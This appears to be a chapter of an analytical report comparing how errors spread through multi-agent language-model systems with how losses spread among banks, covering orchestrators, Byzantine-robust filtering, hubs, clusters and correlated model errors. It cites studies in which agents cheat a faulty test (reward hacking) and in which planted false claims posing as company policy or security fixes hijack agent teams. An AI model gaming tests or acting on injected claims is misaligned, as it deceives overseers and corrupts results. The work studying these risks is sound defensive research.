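The two requirements describe agents that behave differently. An agent that takes a majority vote of 17 answers goes wrong only if at least nine are wrong. In the contagion part of the model, however, each false source has its own chance of persuading the agent, no matter how many other neighbours answer correctly. A real agent might do both, comparing all the answers to its main question but accepting an incidental detail that only one source mentions. More links would then make its main answer more reliable but also expose it to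 more false details.

The proof also assumes that every link carries information both ways. Suppose 17 researchers work alone and send their answers to one editor, who takes a vote. With p at 0.65, the editor is right 90% of the time, the same as agents with 16 links. But no answer returns to the researchers, so the spectral radius is 0. The researchers are still right only 65% of the time, which doesn't matter if readers see only the editor's report. In a one-way pipeline, the main limit on comparing answers is the cost of running 17 researchers.

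Fixing the total amount that each agent communicates can also remove the conflict. Suppose an agent exposes its neighbours to a false claim 1.8 times in total before correcting itself, however many neighbours it has. With 10 neighbours, each gets 0.18 exposures on average, and with 30, each gets 0.06. Niu and colleagues prove that the growth factor is then q × 1.8 in every network where each agent has at least one reader. If q is 2/3, the growth factor is 1.2 whether the network is dense or sparse. In their simulations, the number of links still affected how far errors spread, and the frequency of outbreaks varied between 15.8% and 28.2%.

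This theorem would apply if agents sent each finding to one randomly chosen colleague. It doesn't apply to a note in a shared folder, which every reader gets in full. The same mathematics works if each reader divides a fixed amount of attention among its sources, but the evidence that agents do this is mixed. In Xie and colleagues' codeword experiments, the fitted pass-on probability fell from 0.92 with one source to 0.37 with four. It would have fallen to 0.23 if agents had divided a fixed amount of attention, and stayed at 0.92 if there had been no dilution. Although the fits were rough, they suggest that extra links increase the risk, but less than proportionally.

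### A test that measured exposure more than persuasion

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of xAI's model grok-4.3. They arranged the agents in networks where each agent had two, four or five links, gave them 36 fictional questions with two possible answers each, and planted a false answer in one agent. Then they counted how many of that agent's neighbours adopted the false answer.

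| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the false answer | Share of exposed neighbours | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted it (12 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1/3 | 33% |

These results follow from the experiment's design, so they don't strongly support a constant risk per link. Each agent had a private source with a displayed reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, while every false report from a neighbour had a displayed reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the source with the higher number, or answered that it was unsure if the numbers were equal. Two of the six private sources had a reliability below 0.80, so a third of the exposed agents adopted the false answer. Anyone who knew the rule could have calculated the first-round results without running the model.

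The rule also explains why the final spread stopped at 33%. In the network with five links, every agent saw the false answer at once, and all those with a weaker private source adopted it. Four links were enough to reach the same agents, so a fifth couldn't increase the final spread. Niu and colleagues call the experiment a test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how readily agents adopt false claims. It also didn't measure whether more links made answers more accurate when nobody had planted an error.

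Shen and colleagues came closer to testing both the benefits and the risks of links by planting correct and incorrect outputs in different networks. They found that moderately sparse networks could suppress errors while preserving useful information. This supports giving each agent an intermediate number of links, but it doesn't provide a formula for finding that number.

### Enough links to ignore a few bad sources

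Engineers of distributed computer systems have long studied how many links a network needs if some members, called Byzantine, may send anything, including different messages to different neighbours. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies this work to language models and treats both deliberate attackers and merely unreliable agents as Byzantine.

In their method, every agent scores its own answer and those of its neighbours. It discards up to F neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest, and uses the rest to revise its answer. F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any reliable agent may have. An agent with only F neighbours could end up discarding all their answers, so each agent needs at least F + 1 neighbours.

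The position of links matters as well as their number. Lee and colleagues use a condition called r-robustness, which a network meets if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four, with every possible link inside each group but only one link between them. Every agent has at least three neighbours, yet the network is only 1-robust. If the two agents joined by that link discard each other's answers, the groups can settle on different answers. A complete network of eight agents is 4-robust.

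The method needs an (F + 1)-robust network, so that at least one agent's information can still reach all the others after every agent has discarded F sources. The complete network of eight can therefore tolerate three bad neighbours per agent. This does not guarantee that the information is correct, because an overconfident agent may give its own wrong answer a high score and discard the correct ones.

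In one test, Lee and colleagues connected four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, with three adversarial agents. On their own, the four had solved every problem in a set of competition math problems. Once connected, their accuracy fell to 10% when agents trusted the confidence that others reported, but only to 93% when they scored the answers themselves. Both results were the same whether every agent was linked to every other or the network was sparser.

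Density mattered more in a test with smaller models, but only when agents trusted reported confidence. When they did, average accuracy after discussion was 46% in the complete network and 54% in the sparser one. With the agents' own scoring, it was 62% and 63%. So extra links may do more harm when agents judge their sources badly. But every network in these tests met the robustness condition, so the results can't show what happens in a network that fails it. With seven agents, even the sparser network gave each agent at least four of its six possible neighbours.

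### Shock size as the number of wrong sources

Voting produces a switch much like the one Acemoglu and colleagues found for banks. Suppose nine agents answer the same yes-or-no question, and each then adopts the majority answer, either of all nine or of its own group of three. The table gives the number of agents that are wrong after the vote, averaged over all the ways of distributing the initial wrong answers among the agents.

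| Wrong answers before the vote | One group of nine | Three groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 9 | 5.4 |

When four answers are wrong, the large group corrects all of them. When five are wrong, every agent in the large group ends up wrong, while at least one of the smaller groups always keeps the right answer. As with the banks, the most connected network is best below the limit and worst above it. The number of wrong sources is therefore a reasonable counterpart of shock size for agents that compare answers.

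A bank's loss of 9 does more damage than a loss of 5.5, but a wildly wrong answer from an agent still counts as only one vote. It may do less harm than a plausible wrong answer, because the agents in Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiments needed more support to accept an implausible claim. A bank can absorb larger losses by holding more capital, whereas a simple majority vote always fails once more than half the answers are wrong. If the answers aren't independent, one shared mistake can make most of them wrong at once.

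In the bus pipeline, only R1 reports the number of buses, so one wrong note is already a majority, and adding researchers who study other questions wouldn't change that. When a claim has a single source, extra links only mean that more agents read the error.

Having several researchers count the buses separately would help more. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, taking the majority vote of three researchers reduces the risk of a wrong count from 10% to 2.8%. Two researchers may do even better if the editor checks the table when they disagree, instead of choosing at random. They would disagree 18% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so if the editor always settled disagreements correctly, the risk would be at most 1%.

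These figures assume that the researchers don't see each other's counts before making their own. In the shared-store version they could, so agreement between their notes would be weaker evidence. The pipeline should therefore have more links into the editor, but none between the researchers whose answers the editor compares.

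## Placing orchestrators, hubs and clusters

Two networks with the same number of links can differ greatly in how those links are distributed. In banking systems such as Austria's, a few core banks tend to have many links, while many small banks have few. A network like this withstands most single failures but can collapse if a core bank fails.

Suppose a core bank with capital of 5 has borrowed 2 from each of eight small banks and lent 2 to each of eight others, and every small bank has capital of 1. If one borrower fails and repays nothing, the core bank loses 2 and survives. If one lender fails, the core bank loses nothing. But if the core bank fails and repays nothing, all eight lenders lose 2 each and fail too. Only one of the 17 possible single failures spreads. If three borrowers fail at once, however, the core bank loses 6 and fails, and its eight lenders then fail too.

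With capital of 7, the core bank would have survived that loss. For this reason, international banking rules require the banks that matter most to the system to hold extra capital, between 1% and 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets.

An orchestrator, the central agent that hands out work and collects the results, has a position similar to a core bank's. But a core bank has to bear the loss when a borrower fails, whereas an orchestrator can reject a worker's claim. Its position could therefore make a pipeline either more fragile or safer.

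### An orchestrator spreads errors and can also stop them

Suppose the planner in the bus pipeline becomes an orchestrator. It collects the notes of the four researchers and sends a summary back to all of them, and they no longer read each other's notes directly. Let β<sub>in</sub> be the chance that the planner adopts an error from a researcher, and β<sub>out</sub> the chance that a researcher adopts an error from the planner. An error at the planner can go out to four researchers and come back from each of them, so over two steps it multiplies by 4 × β<sub>in</sub> × β<sub>out</sub>. The square root of this is the multiplier for one step. With n workers,

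growth factor = √(n × β<sub>in</sub> × β<sub>out</sub>) / δ

If both chances are 0.3 and the correction rate δ is 0.5, the growth factor is 1.2. It was 1.8 when the researchers shared a folder, which passes every note to everyone.

Suppose the planner checks the researchers' figures against the city's table and adopts only a quarter as many errors, so β<sub>in</sub> is 0.075. The growth factor halves to 0.6, and the chance that an error goes from R1 through the planner to R2 in two steps falls from 9% to about 2%. But each researcher still has a 30% chance of adopting an error the planner makes itself, because the planner checks only what it receives. An orchestrator will therefore look protective in an experiment that plants errors only among workers and dangerous in one that plants them only in the orchestrator.

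### Errors planted at the centre and at the edge

Xie and colleagues tested two systems with a central agent and three workers, CrewAI and LangGraph. In both, an error planted at the centre reached every agent. When the error was in a worker's instructions, the infection rates were only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

The low rates are hard to interpret. If the count includes the worker with the planted error, the rate would be at least 25% (one agent in four) if that worker always asserted the error. LangGraph's rate was 9.7%, so the worker would have asserted it in at most 39% of runs (4 × 9.7%). A LangGraph worker acts only when the central agent selects it, so in some runs this worker may never have written anything. Those runs can't show whether the central agent would have rejected the error.

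The central agents probably did stop some errors, though. In the codeword experiments, a pass-on probability of 0.67 and a correction rate of zero best fitted this layout. With these values, a worker that kept repeating an error would have a 96% chance of infecting the central agent within three rounds, and the other workers would soon follow. A model with the same pass-on probability in both directions can't explain why errors spread so much further from the centre than from the edge. The difference may arise because workers receive the central agent's messages as instructions to carry out, while the central agent receives theirs as results to evaluate.

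A better experiment would record separately whether the worker asserted the error, whether the central agent adopted it, and how many other workers then adopted it. β<sub>in</sub> and β<sub>out</sub> could be estimated from these records, but not from one overall infection rate.

Two teams with the same central-agent layout can respond very differently to false claims, so the layout alone is not enough to predict how a team will behave. Xie and colleagues also attacked both frameworks with false claims presented as company policy or as urgent security fixes. The claim reached the final output in 42% of CrewAI runs and 99.7% of LangGraph runs. These attacks targeted influential positions, so they don't measure how well the central agent filters its workers' errors.

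### Why an amplification factor of 17.2 is not a measure of contagion

A widely quoted comparison seems to show that orchestrators greatly reduce the spread of errors. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, on tasks such as financial analysis, web browsing and programming. They report that teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with an orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times.

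The first version of the paper, from December 2025, defined this factor as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. But single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so the factor couldn't have exceeded 1.87, even for a team that failed every time. The revised version separates the ratio of failure rates from a "trace-level" factor, and the 17.2 and 4.4 are values of the latter. The trace-level factor uses the text that agents produced during a run to estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. It doesn't track individual errors from one agent to another.

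The table compares the two measures and gives the rates of two kinds of error. The ratios of failure rates are calculated from the paper's average success rates. An omission means an agent left out information it needed from earlier in the task, and a numerical error means its calculations ended up more than 5% off.

| Team | Trace-level factor | Ratio of failure rates | Omissions | Numerical errors |
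|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 1.18 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| Every agent talks to every other | 7.8 | 0.98 | 11.2% | 18.3% |
| Orchestrator, with some direct contact between workers | 5.1 | 1.03 | Not given | 26.4% |
| Orchestrator only | 4.4 | 1.01 | 8.3% | 18.3% |

The independent agents never read each other's work, so none of them could adopt an error from another, and an epidemic model would give them a growth factor of zero. If several made the same mistake, they made it separately, perhaps because they ran on the same model. The final step merged their answers without comparing them, so errors could still reach the result through a lack of checking rather than by spreading between agents.

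Kim and colleagues' own classification of errors also records no coordination failures in independent teams, although these teams have the highest value of the factor, which is supposed to reflect such failures. In the revised statistical analysis, the factor by itself had no significant effect on success (p = 0.66). Each kind of team also has a single value of the factor for all six sets of tasks, so it can't explain why the same layout works well on one task and badly on another. Using 17.2 or 4.4 to measure spread in a contagion model would be a mistake.

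The error rates are more useful. Teams with only an orchestrator had about two-thirds fewer omissions than independent teams, but only about a fifth fewer numerical errors. In the bus pipeline, an orchestrator might therefore notice that nobody had looked up the price of a charger but miss that the number of buses was wrong. Teams whose members all talked to each other had the same rate of numerical errors as the orchestrator teams and a slightly higher success rate, so the benefit doesn't seem to require a central agent.

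The strongest model may not be the best choice for the orchestrator. Kim and colleagues used a web-browsing benchmark to test teams that mixed stronger and weaker models from the same developer. For all three developers they tested, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse. Even if an orchestrator rejects wrong answers, it can't pass on a correct answer that no worker has found. The experiment measured task success, not how errors spread, so it doesn't show which arrangement filters errors best.

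### A central judge helps most when it has answers to compare

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent at a time faulty in six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Average performance, scored from 0 to 100, fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams (where agents talk as equals) and 23.7 in linear teams (where each agent hands its work to the next).

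In the main experiments on hierarchical teams, the faulty agent was always a debater or a problem-solver, never the judge or critic that gave the final answer. The small fall of 5.5 points is therefore evidence that a central agent can filter other agents' errors, but these experiments didn't test what happens when the central agent is faulty.

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the judge's access to several answers to the same question. The orchestrator in the bus pipeline would have this advantage only if more than one researcher counted the buses.

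The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of layout, because the systems didn't all run on the same tasks. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat systems ran only on programming tasks, which suffered most from faulty agents, while both hierarchical systems ran on all four kinds of task. In some hierarchical teams, planted errors improved the results. An obvious mistake could lead another agent to demand a correction, and the revision also fixed an existing mistake. These improvements reduce the average fall, so 5.5 points understates the damage in cases where no agent noticed the error.

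Huang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on agents that give instructions. In the two-agent system Camel, the score on programming tasks was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was faulty. In the linear system MetaGPT, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. Faults in the agent giving instructions did more damage in both systems, but the gap of four to five points was much smaller than the one Xie and colleagues found between the centre and the edge. Huang and colleagues suggest that Camel's second agent struggled to recognise bad instructions because its role was to follow them.

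Suppose the planner in the bus pipeline tells the researchers to study the whole fleet instead of the electric buses. The researchers can't know that the instruction is wrong unless they also see the city's original question, so sending that question to every worker would give the team a chance to catch the orchestrator's errors.

### Hubs in a social network of agents

Larger populations of agents can develop hubs without anyone designing them. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, 2026) collected 1.5 million comments from about 40,000 Moltbook accounts and drew a link from each commenter to the account that wrote the post. Half the accounts wrote at most one comment, while the most active account wrote more than 120,000. The network had a densely connected core of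 343 accounts, or 0.9% of the total.

They then removed accounts and measured the size of the largest group that stayed connected, as a share of its original size. Network scientists have used this kind of test since 2000, when Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed that networks whose nodes have very unequal numbers of connections withstand random failures but break up when someone targets the hubs.

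| Accounts removed | Removed at random | Those with the most commenters | Those that commented on the most authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Randomly removing 20% of accounts left 78% of the original accounts in the group, out of a possible 80%, so hardly any others lost their connection. Removing the 20% that had commented on the most authors left only 15%.

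This resembles the banking result, but removing an agent is different from making it wrong. A failed bank harms its lenders because it stops paying, whereas an agent that has adopted an error keeps sending messages, so the network stays intact and can carry the error further. The removal test shows how much communication would stop if hubs went offline. It also suggests how well quarantining hubs would contain an error, since removing 1% of accounts could shrink the connected group by a quarter. Quarantine would also block correct information and corrections.

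The accounts that spread errors most may not be the ones that hold the network together. An account with many commenters presumably has many readers, so an error in its posts could reach many agents. An account that comments on many authors has read widely, but its comments may have few readers. The removal test by Sodano and colleagues ignored the direction of links, so it can't distinguish these two kinds of account. When direction was included, only a third of the accounts belonged to the largest group in which every account could reach every other, so errors that travel in loops would be confined to a much smaller part of Moltbook than the number of connected accounts suggests.

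### How many agents it takes to overturn an agreement

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of hubs more directly. In their simulations, paired agents each chose one of two words, trying to match, and remembered the results of their last five attempts. To simulate up to 100,000 agents, the researchers used tables of how four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, responded to each possible memory, instead of querying a model for every choice.

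In one experiment, a population of 10,000 agents had already agreed on one word when some were replaced with committed agents that always used the other word. The experiment measured the smallest share of committed agents that changed the population's choice in at least half the runs. In the network with the most unequal connections, the median share was 3% when the committed agents were the hubs, 16% when they were chosen at random, and 35% when they had the fewest links.

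The committed agents had a similar share of the links in all three cases, despite these very different shares of the population. Agents in this network averaged 8.64 links, while the best-connected 2.5% averaged about 55 and the least connected third had four each. By a rough calculation, the committed agents held between 16% and 18% of all link ends in each case. The simulation picked a random link for every interaction, so an agent with ten times as many links took part in ten times as many interactions. The population seems to have switched when committed agents made up about a sixth of all participants, counting an agent once for every interaction it took part in.

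This suggests ranking the agents in a pipeline by how often others read their output. An orchestrator whose output every worker reads in every round would then rank much higher than a single worker. A reference document that agents keep rereading might also matter more than an agent with many links that it seldom uses.

For most of the models, populations were harder to overturn when every agent could meet every other than when there were fewer links. A test that lets all agents talk freely could therefore overestimate how well they would resist a determined minority in a real network. Neither word was correct, and the agents had no evidence to consult, so the percentages should not be used as limits for factual errors, which an agent may be able to check.

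### When clusters help an error and when they hold it back

In a cluster, the agents that one agent reads also read each other. Whether clusters make errors spread further depends on how many sources must repeat an error before an agent adopts it.

Suppose many agents form a ring, and each reads the two nearest agents on each side. Two neighbouring agents are wrong. In a second network, every agent also has four links, but the links are random, and the two wrong agents are not linked and share no readers. The table shows how many other agents adopt the error in the next round if an agent always adopts it once enough of its sources are wrong.

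| Sources needed | Ring | Random links |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 8 |
| Two | 2 | 0 |

If one source is enough to convince an agent, random links spread the error faster, because some agents in the ring hear it twice and the second exposure has no effect. If an agent needs two sources, that repetition makes the error spread. The two newly wrong agents in the ring help to convince the next ones, until the error has gone all the way round, whereas in the random network it may never start to spread. Network scientists call the first pattern simple contagion and the second complex contagion.

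Banerjee and Moghaddas found that clusters helped claims spread among models that adopted them along an S-shaped curve. They placed 30 agents in a ring or in a network with mostly random links. On average, 67% of agents ended up adopting the claim in the ring and 43% in the random network. The result held with a second model (83% against 65%) and with claims about travel times instead of the weather (62% against 48%).

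The ring's measure of clustering, 0.60, implies that each agent had six neighbours. The simulation converted the share of neighbours that had adopted a claim into a number of peers out of ten, so one neighbour counted as 1.7 peers and two as 3.3. A claim that needed support from three peers therefore needed two neighbours to have adopted it, which is much easier to achieve in a cluster.

This comparison used claims close to the tipping point, where most agents adopted the claim in some runs and few did in others. In either network, a very plausible claim would have spread to almost every agent, and a very implausible one to almost none. Banerjee and Moghaddas also cite Wan, Riedl and Lazer, who found that clusters help a claim spread only if adoption is very unlikely after one exposure and very likely after several.

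*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides weak evidence in the opposite direction. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. In 12 networks of 256 agents with six neighbours each, cheating reached 34% of agents where the links were random and 26% where the agents formed clusters. Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

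Simple contagion would predict this direction, and Vaid's experiments with smaller teams give a reason to expect it. When agents running the model used in the networks saw one cheat that the system had accepted, the share that cheated rose from 44% to 96%, so a second example could add little. However, the networks didn't label any cheat as accepted, so a single example may have been less persuasive there.

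Cheating must also have begun in several places. Only six agents, about 3% of those free to choose, could see the planted cheater's work at first, but 11% of agents cheated in the next round in the networks where nobody posted warnings. The layout matters less when there are several starting points, because the behaviour doesn't have to spread as far. The two studies are therefore compatible, but only Banerjee and Moghaddas's result is clear enough to support a conclusion about clusters.

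### Clusters and orchestrators in the bus pipeline

The number of buses has only one source in the bus pipeline, so simple contagion is the better guide to how that error spreads. Complex contagion is more relevant to a disputed claim, such as the claim that the city should replace its older buses first. A group of researchers who read each other's notes could convince one another of such a claim even if each would have doubted it coming from a single colleague.

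Dividing a large team into groups with few links between them could contain both kinds of error, but it would work better against errors that agents accept only from two wrong sources. Suppose two groups of four agents have only one link between them. If agents need two wrong sources, an error can't cross that link even if every agent in one group has accepted it. If they need only one, the error crosses with that link's pass-on probability, and a check would be most useful there.

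An orchestrator that summarises each group's work for the other can undo this protection. If it writes that "the researchers found" something, the other group can't tell whether four researchers found it separately or one found it and the other three copied it. The summary may then persuade agents that would have rejected the same claim from one researcher. The orchestrator should pass on who reported each claim and what evidence they used.

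## Looking for shared dependencies and a fire-sale mechanism

The matrix of who reads whom doesn't show what agents have in common, such as an underlying model or a source. Agents clearly share these dependencies, just as banks hold the same bonds. It is less clear whether agents do anything like the forced selling in a fire sale, which can turn a small loss into a crisis.

### Why a loss of 1 can lead to a sale of 19

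Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, which leaves equity (also called capital) of 5. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is 20. The bank then loses 1 on a bad loan, which leaves assets of 99, equity of 4 and leverage of almost 25. To bring leverage back to 20, it sells 19 of its assets and repays debt with the money, leaving assets of 80. Raising 0.95 of new equity to repay debt would also restore the ratio, but investors may not want to put money into a troubled bank.

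*Playing with fire* (2020), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, gives two main reasons why banks sell assets under stress. They need cash to repay creditors who withdraw their money, or they want to reduce risk, for example to comply with regulations.

Suppose the bank's other assets are all bonds, and a second bank with the same leverage holds 100 of the same bonds. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01%, the first bank's sale of 19 lowers it by 0.19%. The second bank loses 0.19 and has to sell 3.6 to restore its leverage. The first bank loses 0.15 on the 80 it has left and has to sell another 2.9. Together they sell 6.5 in this second round, about a third of the first, so the process fades. But if each unit sold lowers the price by 0.04%, they sell 26 in the second round, which is more than the original 19.

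### What the models of fire sales assume

Cifuentes, Ferrucci and Shin (2005), in *Liquidity risk and contagion*, added a market price to Eisenberg and Noe's clearing rule. Each bank in their model must keep its equity above a minimum share of its assets, valued at current prices. A bank that falls short first sells assets with a stable price, then an illiquid asset whose price depends on how much all the banks sell:

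p = e<sup>−αs</sup>

Here, s is the total amount sold and α determines how quickly the price falls. A lower price also reduces what each bank can pay its creditors, so losses through loans and losses through prices reinforce each other.

A minimum gives banks more room than a target. After its loss, the bank in the example has equity of 4.04% of its assets. It would have to sell if the minimum were 5%, but not if it were 4%. Regulators can also relax the rule. British insurers normally had to show that they would survive a further 25% fall in share prices. Cifuentes and colleagues report that the authorities suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and weakened it in 2002 to prevent forced sales.

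*Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2014) models banks that always return to a fixed leverage target and sell some of every asset they own, in proportion to their holdings. These sales lower each asset's price in proportion to the amount sold. A bank sells an amount equal to its assets times its debt-to-equity ratio times its percentage loss, which in the example is 100 × 19 × 1%, or 19.

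In this model, the damage a bank does to others depends on its size, its leverage, its loss, and how illiquid and widely held its assets are. A small bank with high leverage can therefore be very vulnerable to other banks' sales without posing much danger to them. Greenwood and colleagues applied the model to European banks in the debt crisis of 2010–11. They found that modest injections of equity into the right banks would have more than halved the system's vulnerability, but that merging the most exposed banks would have achieved little.

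If all banks hold one asset and have the same leverage, each round of sales in this model is larger than the last when

price impact per unit × total holdings × debt-to-equity ratio > 1

This corresponds to the growth factor for agents. With the smaller price impact in the example, the left side is 0.0001 × 180 × 19, or about 0.34.

Caccioli reviews a model of overlapping portfolios that compares two kinds of bank. Passive banks keep their assets until they become insolvent and then sell everything, while active banks sell some assets after each loss to return to their target leverage. The system is less stable with active banks, especially when they pursue that target aggressively. Each bank makes itself safer by selling, but its sales lower the value of the assets other banks hold.

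Fire sales in these models require that banks hold assets with a shared price, that something makes them sell when they lose money, and that their selling lowers the price further.

### A shared loss can occur without a spiral

If banks could sell any amount without moving the price, Greenwood and colleagues' measure of contagion would be zero. A fall in bond prices would still hurt every bank that owned bonds because of their common exposure, but there would be no feedback, in which one bank's sales lower prices and cause additional losses at other banks.

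The same distinction is useful for agents. If a model tends to misread tables with merged cells, every agent that runs on it may make the same mistake. Their mistakes don't make the model worse, so this is a common exposure without feedback. Feedback occurs only if agents' reactions damage something they share and that damage leads other agents to react the same way.

The remedies differ too. An engineer can reduce a common exposure by using different models or sources. Changing the rule that makes agents react, or slowing their reactions, helps more against feedback.

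### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if errors were random. On another, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if errors were random.

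Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies with similar accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, because better models made more similar mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

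*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) also found that more capable models behaved more alike. Seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each response that could be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then correlated what was left for each pair of models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would provide.

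In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall exactly together. Spiro concludes that the three models act like "a single oracle with noise".

These correlations overstate how many faults the models share. Spiro calculates an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The same outcome is subtracted from every forecast of an event, which makes forecasters' errors correlate. If two forecasters chose unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25, and half the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen,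 by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The test detected no effect, but it could easily have missed a small one.

### What ten copies of a model are worth

If agents' errors are correlated, averaging their answers removes less of the error. Suppose N agents' errors each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

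(σ² / N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The average of n independent agents would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be as good as the N correlated ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents with a correlation (ρ) of 0.68, the effective number of independent agents is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here.

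| Correlation | 3 agents | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The correlations in the table come from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They ran four small open models separately on questions with two possible answers. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. The agents never saw each other's answers, so they can't have adopted each other's errors.

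The researchers also let ten copies of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers in a simulated market. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2%). When they varied the number of agents from 5 to 40, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, and the effective number between 1.4 and 1.5.

Part of the correlation seems to come from training models to give the answers people prefer. In a model with 70 billion parameters, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so engineers can't avoid models trained this way without losing accuracy. In one test, giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

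These exact numbers may not apply to other tasks, because the questions were about popular misconceptions, which models are especially likely to share. Begin and colleagues describe the effective number as a proxy for what a market does, so for a decision by vote it is better to calculate the risk directly.

With independent errors, a majority vote of three researchers reduces the risk of a wrong bus count from 10% to 2.8%. One simple way to represent a correlation of 0.68 is to assume that all three get the same result in 68% of cases and err independently in the rest. The majority is then wrong 7.7% of the time. With a correlation of 0.40, it is wrong 5.7% of the time.

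Correlated errors do even more damage when an editor uses two researchers and checks the table when they disagree. A correlation of 0.68 raises the chance that both are wrong from 1% to 7.1%, and because the two usually agree, the editor rarely has a reason to check. A reviewer that runs on the same model may also miss the error.

### A risk that more agents can't dilute

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proves a similar result for rare failures that affect every agent at once. In its model, the harm done by each agent has a part of its own and a part that comes from a fault in the shared model. As the number of agents grows, the average harm in the worst outcomes approaches

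Mp / (1 − τ) + μ

Here p is the probability of the shared fault, M is the average harm it does to each agent, and μ is the average harm from agents' own errors. The worst outcomes are the worst fraction 1 − τ of cases, and the formula applies if p ≤ 1 − τ.

Suppose the shared fault occurs 3% of the time and adds harm of 1, while agents' own errors cause average harm of 0.15. The overall average is then 0.18. The worst 5% of cases include every case with the shared fault, so three-fifths of them have it, and their average harm is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shared fault, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases would approach 0.15 in a large group, because agents' own errors average out.

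The result follows almost directly from the assumption that one fault affects everyone. It is still a useful warning, because a company could see 2,000 agents perform well for months and conclude that the number of agents makes it safe. According to the formula, the company could halve M by halving the share of agents that depend on the faulty model, but doubling the number of agents would not change M.

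*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* illustrates the effects of common exposure with a hiring simulation. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with an expected 0.3% (0.75<sup>20</sup>) if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably less suited to the job, so the difference doesn't measure shared errors alone. But applying to more firms did little to help applicants whom the models misjudged in the same way.

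The monograph then lets agents respond to each other. If each agent takes on a fraction λ of the average harm done by its peers, total harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). With λ at 0.5, the 0.75 in the example becomes 1.5. For a constant λ and a large number of agents, this amplifies an existing shared risk but doesn't create one.

However, if agents rely more on each other in a crisis, they can create a shared risk even if each one uses a different model. Suppose their own errors cause average harm of 0.15, and λ rises from 0 to 0.5 during crises, which occur 3% of the time. Harm then doubles to 0.30 in every crisis, and the average over the worst 5% of cases is 0.24, regardless of the number of agents.

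The monograph calls the assumption about crises a conjecture. It cites experiments by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. Language models therefore don't necessarily imitate others more than people do, but nobody has tested whether they imitate more under stress.

### Shared folders create links, but not fire sales

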